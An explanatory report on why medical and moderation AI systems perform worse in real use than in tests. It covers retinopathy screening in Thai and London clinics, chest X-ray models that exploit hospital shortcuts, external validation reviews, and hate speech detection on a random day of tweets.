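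The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020) adds in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that lighting varied between clinics and some photographs had blurs or dark areas.

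Lighting matters because the camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* (Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2020) describes the Thai programme's usual method as one photograph per eye, without drops to widen the pupil. Results from other countries suggest that working without drops can leave more images ungradable. In a US test of another system, EyeArt, 12.5% of images were ungradable without drops, compared with 2.7% when staff used drops for patients who needed them. In India, a team had patients sit in a dark room for two minutes before the photograph, and about 96% of the images were good enough. One drawback of drops is that their effect can last four to six hours.

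The make of camera seems to have mattered less. Grzybowski and colleagues cite a test of Google's system on 15,351 photographs from seven cameras, in which sensitivity ranged from 90% to 99% and specificity from 93% to 98%.

Google could also have lowered the quality threshold, which would have led to fewer rejections but more results based on photographs in which a shadow might hide disease. Nurses believed some of the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes. They may often have been right, but they had no specialist's grade to confirm it.

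### A morning at the clinic

The study's rules initially required every patient with a rejected photograph to see an ophthalmologist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes retook or edited a photograph to get it accepted while other patients waited.

The internet connection caused further delays, because each image had to reach Google's servers before the system could grade it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours. Testing the model on stored images would not have revealed these delays.

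During the study, the researchers changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph with the patient's medical records and decided whether the patient needed to travel. Beede says this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety. The new rule also returned some of the work to the specialists whose time the system was meant to save.

### High accuracy in the same programme

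*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. This was probably the accuracy study that Beede's team worked alongside, since the dates fit and the two papers share authors. If so, the same deployment produced both the good results and the disrupted mornings.

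The study included 7,651 patients in the same country where the system had earlier rejected many photographs. Clinics received the system's results in real time, and retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard. The target was vision-threatening disease, a stricter category than referable disease. The system found 91.4% of cases and the specialists found 84.8%, with almost identical specificity (95.4% and 95.5%).

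The researchers excluded patients whose eyes could not be photographed and those already diagnosed with severe disease. They report that 31.5% of patients were referred. The reasons for referral included signs of disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so the figure measures specialists' workload better than the rate of disease.

*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the study, points out that the benefits to the service were implied but unproven. For example, the study did not show that patients were more likely to attend a specialist appointment after an instant result. The second readers were retina specialists, unlike the programme's usual graders, so a routine service might not match the study's specificity.

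### Counting the photographs without a result

A screening service can get worse while its model stays accurate. Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening, 100 of them have vision-threatening disease, and the system rejects the photographs of 200. Suppose also that disease is equally common among those 200, and that the system performs on everyone else as it did in the Thai accuracy study.

Of the 800 patients with a result, the system flags 73 of the 80 with disease and 33 of the 720 without it. If the clinic also refers everyone whose photograph failed, specialists see 306 people, 93 of them with the disease. If the system had graded all 1,000 patients with the same accuracy, specialists would have seen about 132 people, 91 of them with the disease. Rejected photographs therefore more than double the number of people who have to travel to a specialist, and the share of those people who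 have the disease falls from 69% to 30%.

Detection also depends on patients attending the second appointment. If only half of the 200 do, 10 people with disease go undetected, in addition to the 7 the system missed.

The system's published accuracy could look very different depending on how researchers count the 200.

| Treatment of patients with rejected photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity |
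|---|---|---|
| Left out | 73 of 80 (91%) | 687 of 720 (95%) |
| Counted as referrals | 93 of 100 (93%) | 687 of 900 (76%) |
| Counted as having no result | 73 of 100 (73%) | 687 of 900 (76%) |

If a study leaves out patients whose photographs the system rejected, its results measure the model's skill on readable photographs. If it counts them as referrals, the results describe a service in which every one of them sees a specialist, as the original Thai rules intended. If it counts them as having no result, the results reflect what the clinic knows at the end of the day. Under the referral method, a system that rejected every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100%. Studies therefore need to report the share of patients rejected alongside whichever figure they use, and preferably how many of those patients a specialist later examined.

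### Seven systems on the same veterans

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven commercial algorithms from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans, whatever the quality of the images. Two Veterans Affairs health systems, in Seattle and Atlanta, had collected the photographs for routine screening from 2006 to 2018. The researchers compared the algorithms' results with the original grades and with new expert grades for a random subset, which Retina Today puts at 7,379 images.

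The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. One algorithm found only 72.4% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced kind. Only one algorithm performed as well as the human screeners, according to the University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*.

All seven algorithms were tested on the same photographs, so easier patients can't explain why one did better than another. But the study doesn't show how much of any algorithm's shortfall came from poor photographs. Results also differed between Seattle and Atlanta, which surprised the researchers. They suggested cameras and technique as one possible reason.

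The test used photographs that the clinics actually took, and a buyer needs to know what the software will do with them. A manufacturer could object, with some justification, that many fell short of the minimum quality its product needs, since in live use a nurse could retake a bad photograph while the patient was still in the chair. The products on the market may be weaker overall than the results suggest, because only five of the 23 invited companies took part, as Aaron Lee notes in *AI algorithms a work in progress*.

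### Eight systems in London

In the largest recent comparison, Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on consecutive screening visits in north-east London from 2021 and 2022, and analysed 201,438 of those visits. The companies had not trained their systems on these images and could not see the human grades. If a system could not assess a patient's images, the researchers counted that as a flag, because a person would have to look at them.

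Human graders found the images from about 5,600 visits, or 2.8%, ungradable. The last column of the table, calculated from the published totals, shows how many of those visits each system flagged. The sensitivity and false alarm columns exclude these visits.

| System | Sensitivity for referable disease | False alarms among patients without it | Share of all visits flagged | Share of ungradable visits flagged |
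|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 84% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% | 96% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% | 77% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 56% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% | 51% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% | 36% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 56% |

In Thailand, the system rejected photographs that nurses thought were readable. The last column shows the opposite fault in London, where MONA gave a negative result for almost two-thirds of the visits whose images trained graders could not read. A study that left out ungradable images would have missed both faults.

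England expects its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Only Remidio met both standards, although six of the eight systems had a second threshold that gave fewer false alarms and found fewer cases. Specificity matters less if the systems are used as Rudnicka and colleagues propose, to clear low-risk patients and send the rest to human graders. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of a grader's time, whereas in Thailand it could make the patient miss a day's work. Even with NEC's system, which flagged nearly three-quarters of visits, graders would not have to review the remaining quarter or so.

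All eight systems were good at finding advanced disease. They flagged 95.8% to 99.5% of the 1,978 visits with proliferative retinopathy, so each missed between about 10 and 83. Human graders doing the first reading called 95.8% of these cases referable and saw some retinopathy in 98.4%. Most of the variation in overall sensitivity came from mild retinopathy with damage to the macula, which made up three-quarters of referable cases. Human graders also often disagree on these cases.

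Sensitivity varied with age in some systems. MONA's fell from 90% in patients under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 and over, while EyeArt's stayed above 97% in every age group. Rudnicka and colleagues think cataracts and small pupils probably explain the poorer results in older people, and human graders also did worse with these patients. When the researchers also flagged everyone with eyesight of 6/12 or worse, the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 84% to 87%.

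These results look much better than those from the veterans study, but the studies differ in too many ways to credit the software alone. London staff widened every patient's pupils and took at least two photographs of each eye, so the images were probably cleaner. The software was newer, and the definition of referable disease may have differed. Only three of the five companies from the veterans study took part. The other two, Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, received invitations, as did Google, but their systems are not among the eight.

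### Use in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared three systems, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026): LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), EyeArt and Aeye-DS. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 96.8% on Messidor-2, a set of stored images, but 87.2% in the trial at American primary care sites that led to its clearance. The trial also used a more demanding reference standard, so working conditions may account for only part of the difference.

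*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most of the evidence still concerns diagnostic accuracy. Few trials have measured what happens to patients. The London comparison used stored images, so it could not measure how many patients would have needed a second photograph or how long they would have waited for a result.

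## Chest X-ray models tested at other hospitals

Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray can show a metal letter marking the patient's left or right side, printed text, monitor wires, tubes, and borders that depend on how the patient stood. This clutter varies between hospitals, so a network can learn to use it to make predictions. Large public collections of chest X-rays make it easy to test a model on images from hospitals outside its training data.

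### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They copied the design of CheXNet, a 2017 model whose developers had reported that it matched radiologists at detecting pneumonia. They trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured AUC on images not used in training.

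| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network's AUC was 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and the Mount Sinai network's AUC was 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. Neither network's AUC fell by a statistically significant amount in Indiana, but the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a real drop.

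The network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital's images separately. The pooled AUC was so high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no other information, gave an AUC of 0.861.

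A network can use this difference only if it recognises the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do only that, and it identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal side markers were strong clues, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, processing or file compression could leave traces across the whole image.

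### How hospital identity becomes a shortcut

An invented example shows why a network would learn to recognise the hospital. Hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays. Hospital A has 300 patients with pneumonia and hospital B has 10. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

Training rewards a network for giving each image an accurate probability of pneumonia. Based on the source alone, the odds of pneumonia are 300 to 700 for an image from A and 10 to 990 for an image from B. A shadow multiplies these odds by four (80% divided by 20%), and clear lungs divide them by four.

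| Image | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Hospital A, shadow | 63% |
| Hospital A, clear lungs | 10% |
| Hospital B, shadow | 4% |
| Hospital B, clear lungs | 0.3% |

A patient with clear lungs at A therefore gets a higher score than a patient with a shadow at B. The scores are correct for these two hospitals but not for hospital C, where half the X-ray machines produce images like A's and half produce images like B's, regardless of who is ill. The network still raises the score of every image that looks like A's.

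| What the network uses | AUC on A and B pooled | AUC within A or within B | AUC at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shadow only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A developer who compared these networks on the pooled internal test would choose the one that uses both cues, even though it does much worse at C than the one that uses only the shadow. Testing A and B separately would show that 0.90 was too high but would not reveal the fall to 0.65.

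Zech and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real images. They drew 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. With those rates reversed, it scored 0.849 on the pooled test and 0.683 in Indiana.

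The internal scores clearly rose, but the harm in Indiana is less certain because, with 39 cases, the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai images did about as well in Indiana (0.815) as within Mount Sinai (0.805). Most of its drop from 0.931 therefore came from losing an advantage that existed only in the pooled test.

Calibration worsened more than ranking. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, and 10.4 for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai.

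Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

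Some of the drop in performance between NIH and Mount Sinai may be due to differences in labelling. Zech and colleagues' software labelled a Mount Sinai image positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than NIH's.

### COVID-19 detectors with two separate sources

Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH differed by a factor of almost 30, so a model could predict pneumonia partly by recognizing the hospital. Many early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger shortcut, because their developers took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative images from another. A model could label every image in such a dataset correctly by recognizing which collection it came from.

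DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their positive images came from a public collection drawn from scientific papers and other online sources. Their negatives were the 112,120 NIH images, which predate the pandemic. They also built a second dataset that seemed safer because both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, although the positives and negatives still came from different collections and periods.

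DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and used the other as the external test. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for the first detector and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the Spanish one. They say the first detector lost half of its performance, which is right if performance is measured from 0.5, the score for guessing.

The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on outside images. X-rays published as figures may also show unusually obvious disease, while the Spanish images were labelled from laboratory tests, so some positive ones could show clear lungs. But when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

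One difference between the collections, the direction of the X-rays, could even have misled a network. X-rays usually pass through a standing patient from back to front, but often from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. In Spain, 58% of images in the positive collection were front-to-back, compared with 5% in the negative one. In the other dataset, 26% of positive images and 40% of negative images were front-to-back. A network that learned from the Spanish images to associate front-to-back views with COVID-19 would have applied that rule to a dataset where those views were more common among negative images.

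*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) similarly notes that, according to several systematic reviews, most of the hundreds of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays failed external testing. Performance can also fall within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 model on two patient datasets collected at the same institution over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other.

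The detectors that DeGrave and colleagues examined probably harmed few patients. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. But DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### What the image explanations showed

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, image edges, the diaphragm, and arrows drawn on figures for publication.

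They then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images as positive ones, and positive images as negative ones. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders. The detectors could therefore have used both real signs of disease and many shortcuts.

The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image to check whether the detector relied on a shortcut. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%, although the lungs had not changed. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, also raised the probability, but only to about 1%. These experiments altered just a few images, so they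 show that the cues can strongly affect a prediction, but not how often they determine the result.

### How large the loss usually is

The COVID-19 detectors are extreme cases. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms for many kinds of medical image. On its performance scale of 0 to 1, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 counts as at least "modest" and a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 as "substantial".

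| Change in external tests | Algorithms | Share of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 70 | 81% |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 42 | 49% |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 21 | 24% |

Of the 86 algorithms, 70 scored lower outside. "Any decrease" is a weak standard, since chance alone would make about half of them score slightly lower even if they did equally well everywhere, but 70 is far more than half. The importance of a fall also depends on the starting point. A fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, from 5% to 10%, while a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 raises that share by only a fifth, from 25% to 30%.

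Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found that performance fell by an average of 6% in the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison. Results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 60 of the 77 lost 10% or less. The two reviews broadly agree, but both cover studies from 2015 to 2019 and probably share some. Compared with the results in these reviews, the losses of Zech and colleagues' single-hospital pneumonia networks were ordinary, while those of the COVID-19 detectors were two or three times Yu's threshold for a substantial fall.

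Both reviews cover only algorithms that someone tested externally and published. Of the 535 studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, only 169 (31%) used external validation. Developers have less reason to run an external test if they suspect the model will fail, or to publish the result if it does. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many published scores are high. The typical untested model may therefore lose more than 6%, but how much more is unknown.

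External scores can also be too high. The largest gain on outside data in Yu and colleagues' review came on a public set of breast ultrasound images. They attributed the gain to the set's very straightforward examples, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. They found no study feature that predicted how far performance fell. Neither a larger development dataset nor one from more institutions made a significant difference.

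Some chest X-ray models have performed well in outside tests. *CheXternal* (2021) applied eight models, without adjusting them, to images from an outside source. None did significantly worse than radiologists, and five did significantly better. Comparing a model with radiologists is often more useful to a hospital than measuring its drop in accuracy, because a model can lose some accuracy and still match the hospital's doctors.

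### Newer models

Many developers now start with a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) adapted DINOv3, which Meta had trained on unlabeled ordinary images, to chest X-rays. DINOv3 was a better starting point than older ones when the networks received higher-resolution images, and this advantage carried over to other hospitals. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the networks lost there.

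Older kinds of networks can still rank patients well at new hospitals. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network with the same basic design as Zech and colleagues' on the NIH images, then tested it on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Average AUC across eight findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, while average AUC across ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Better labels probably explain much of the rise, because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

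The thresholds carried over much less well. At Stanford, the network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs (edema) fell from 42% to under 1% (one of 121 cases), and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. The network still ranked patients well for both conditions, with AUCs above 0.82. A new threshold might therefore recover many of these cases, as it did for the breast cancer model that Roschewitz and colleagues tested on a different scanner, but the hospital would first need to notice the problem. Sensitivity also rose in some cases, as when a second network's sensitivity for partly collapsed lung tissue went from 50% to 70%.

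*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similar failures. The network that did best on held-out NIH images had a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9% on images from another American dataset, so it flagged almost none of them. Across the datasets, measures that depend on a threshold or on precision fell much more than AUC.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could warn a doctor about individual errors. They measured how far each map concentrated on the chest and combined this with the network's confidence. Adding this measure never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUC. For one network, concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. DeGrave and colleagues had recommended requiring image explanations before clinical use. Their own results support a narrower use, which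 is to look for shortcuts across many images and then confirm them by editing the images.

There is less evidence about general multimodal models, which take in both text and images. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5, which is no longer a current model, improved greatly on an earlier model. The paper's imaging tests covered brain tumours, tissue slides and mammograms, so they don't show how a model's accuracy on chest X-rays changes between hospitals.

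Images that a model has never seen are also getting harder to find. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of medical models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, notes that one of them, CheXficient, had used the Hanoi collection in training, so its score on that collection is not external validation. For the other models, the audit could neither confirm nor rule out such exposure.

It is unclear whether the gap between hospitals has narrowed since 2018. Chapagai and colleagues found average losses of 0.033 and 0.041 for their two networks at Stanford, smaller than the 0.055 and 0.085 that Zech and colleagues found between NIH and Mount Sinai. But the newer figures average eight findings, the older ones cover only pneumonia, and the labels differ. The threshold failures at Stanford provide no evidence of improvement.

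### When the next hospital has the same shortcut

External validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the chest drain as a typical shortcut for models that detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors everywhere treat the condition with these drains, so the shortcut can still work at a new hospital.

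Suppose 60 of every 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain, both at the hospital that developed a model and at the one that tests it. The model flags all 60 of these but only 10 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 70% at both hospitals, so the external test shows no drop. In an emergency department, where patients have not yet had a drain and most need a diagnosis, its sensitivity is 25%. Testing the model at ten more hospitals with the same mix of patients would not reveal this problem, but reporting sensitivity separately for images without drains would.

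The COVID-19 detectors' external AUC of 0.76 may also have come partly from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. They also found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help a detector in both datasets if more men than women tested positive in each.

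Researchers can look for such cues by editing or hiding them, as in the masking experiments on radar images, or by checking a dataset before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative images, the property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. It can only find shortcuts that researchers have thought to test for. A network that responds only to sharpness, for example, would not detect a chest drain.

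## Hate speech detection on an ordinary day of posts

Hate speech is language that attacks people because they belong to a group, such as a religion, nationality or gender. Most large platforms ban it but receive too many posts for people to read, so software scores each post. The platform may then delete a high-scoring post, show it to fewer people or send it to a human moderator. The clutter here is other language that resembles hate speech, such as insults, swearing and posts that quote a slur to condemn it.

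### Test sets built by keyword

Hate speech is rare, so researchers who labeled random posts would spend most of their time on harmless ones. They usually search for posts containing hateful words instead. *Hate Lingo* (2018), for example, describes a collection of 28,318 tweets that contained listed hate terms, mentioned another user and included a word such as "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample of these tweets to be hateful.

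Collecting test posts by keyword search makes hate far more common in the test set than in a real feed. The search also misses hate that uses none of the search terms, along with most of the ordinary posts that could cause false alarms. For example, an insult to a referee or a sarcastic reply to a stranger is included only if it contains one of the terms.

### A random sample of one day's tweets

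Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, labelled a random sample instead. They started with all of the roughly 375 million tweets and retweets posted in a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022. Another team had collected these about ten minutes after posting, so Twitter had little time to remove any. Tonneau and colleagues dropped the retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four countries where English is Twitter's main language, 240,000 in all.

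Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. "Offensive" covered insults, threats and swearing that did not attack a group. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 times (French) to 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

The researchers measured models by average precision. They ranked the posts by score and, at each hateful post, calculated precision as the share of posts up to that point that were hateful. Average precision is the mean of those figures. If a list contains three hateful posts, at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the precision is 100% at the first, 67% at the second and 50% at the third, so average precision is 72%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the prevalence of hateful posts, which is 0.7% in a typical HateDay sample.

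Across all models, average precision was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. It was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that researchers wrote by hand. The table shows the model that did best on HateDay in each language.

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40% | 97% | 38% |
| Spanish | 51% | 96% | 34% |
| German | 64% | 97% | 19% |
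| Portuguese | 31% | 95% | 15% |
| Indonesian | 66% | – | 11% |
| Arabic | 19% | 90% | 10% |
| English | 53–59% | 95% | 10% |
| Turkish | 31% | – | 7% |

The paper gives two academic figures for English. Perspective, a widely used commercial service, was the best model in every language but German. The HateDay scores are imprecise because each sample contains so few hateful tweets. The English score has a margin of 3.5 points either way.

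### Why some languages did better

Perspective's score barely fell in French. French had the fewest offensive tweets for each hateful one, but this ratio can't fully explain the small drop, because the best open-source French model fell from 36% to 16% on the same tweets.

Average precision was 23% in the European languages and 9% in the others. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the gap, since English has by far the most and scored only 10%. Tonneau and colleagues found that models did better where academic datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). In India, 41% of hate was religious, which researchers have studied heavily, and the best model scored 43%. In German, up to 66% of hate was political, which academic datasets often neglect.

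Datasets in a single language can also overrepresent some of the countries where it is spoken. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that English datasets drew too heavily on the US and UK, and that Arabic and Spanish datasets had similar biases.

The prevalence of hate speech explains little of the difference in detection performance between languages. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled a larger sample from the same day under Twitter's own, narrower policy, which did not protect political groups. Hateful tweets made up 0.6% of the French sample and 0.5% of the Turkish one, yet Perspective's average precision was 31% in French and 2% in Turkish, which it doesn't support.

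### Low prevalence and offensive posts

Low prevalence explains much more of the gap between test sets and the feed than confusion with offensive posts does. The HateDay paper doesn't separate the two effects, but its results allow a rough estimate.

In most of the samples, flagging the highest-scoring 1% of tweets caught 20–40% of the hateful ones. If 700 of 100,000 tweets are hateful and flagging 1% catches 30% of them, 210 of the 1,000 flagged tweets are hateful, a precision of 21%. Offensive tweets made up about 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. If that share holds for all 1,000 flagged tweets, 320 are offensive and the remaining 470 are neutral.

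| Per 100,000 posts | Hateful posts flagged | Offensive posts flagged | Neutral posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed with 0.7% hateful | 210 | 320 | 470 | 21% |
| Same feed, with no offensive posts flagged | 210 | 0 | 470 | 31% |
| Test set with 30% hateful, same error rates | 9,000 | 226 | 331 | 94% |

Low prevalence is therefore the larger problem. It cuts precision from 94% to 21%, and a model that never mistook an offensive post for a hateful one would still reach only 31%. The two causes also compound each other. The model in the table flags fewer than 5% of offensive tweets, but if these are ten times as common as hateful ones, it still flags more offensive tweets than hateful ones.

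Real test sets are harder than the last row suggests. Their non-hateful posts often contain the same keywords as the hateful ones, whereas most tweets in a feed are about something else. This may be one reason average precision on the academic datasets was only 40%.

Some false alarms came from neutral tweets that quoted hate speech or differed from it by a few letters. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but no one could tell without seeing the conversation. Even extreme wording can be misleading. In the 2026 study, researchers searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that called for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, and only five of the 90 matches were hateful.

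People disagree about these cases too. In one group of 423 tweets whose final label was "hateful", all three annotators had chosen that label for only 103. A model's "error" may therefore match the label that one of the annotators chose.

### What this means for human reviewers

The share of all posts that moderators have to read is

share reviewed = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ precision

Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hateful ones. For English tweets, that is 5.1 million a day. At a prevalence of 0.4%, moderators would read about 31 tweets for each hateful one they found.

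Tonneau and colleagues (2026) assume that one person reads 100 tweets an hour, which is 800 in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, reviewing 5.1 million tweets a day would take about 6,400 people, or about 19,000 if three people read each tweet to settle disagreements.

The models still save moderators a great deal of work. In the 2026 study, the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of all the hateful ones. A moderator reading tweets at random would have to read about half of them to find as many. The models rank posts fairly well, but no threshold gives both high sensitivity and high precision.

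Moderators could also prioritize posts that many people see. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% had received 80% of the engagement with hate. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewing popular, high-scoring tweets first could prevent 80% of this engagement, at a cost of 2.9% of Twitter's annual revenue in one version of the paper and 7.9% in a later one. With the number of moderators it reported in 2023, Twitter could have prevented about a quarter of the engagement.

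In practice, Twitter did much less. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had suspended the accounts behind only 9% of them. Scams and adult content were much more likely to disappear. Even tweets with explicit threats were no more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, so weak software can't be the only reason so many hateful tweets stayed online.

### HateCheck and tests across datasets

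An average score doesn't show which posts a model gets wrong, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of test cases for 29 functions. They chose the functions after reviewing research and interviewing civil society groups. The cases for each function share one correct answer. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a model should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not.

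Other functions cover slurs, swearing and replies that quote hate speech to oppose it. Röttger and colleagues tested strong academic models and two commercial ones and found critical weaknesses. If a model flags most of the quotations, its developers know what kind of training examples to add.

HateCheck therefore anticipated some of the errors that later appeared in HateDay, especially the confusion between using hate speech and mentioning it. It could not show how often those errors would occur, because most of its cases are hateful. Real replies are also often ambiguous, whereas *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten languages, notes that the non-hateful test cases are unambiguous.

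Of six models tested in English, one from Facebook scored highest on HateCheck, at 98.7%, but scored 4.2% on HateDay. The other five ranked in the same order on both tests, though the margins of error are too wide for this to be strong evidence that HateCheck predicts how models rank on HateDay.

Another check is external validation, which tests a model on datasets that other teams built. In 2019, groups led by Aymé Arango and Michael Wiegand warned that biased datasets could make models look better than they were. The academic scores in HateDay come largely from such tests, because Tonneau and colleagues ran each model on a sample from all the available datasets in its language. One English model scored 38% on the combined datasets and 9% on HateDay.

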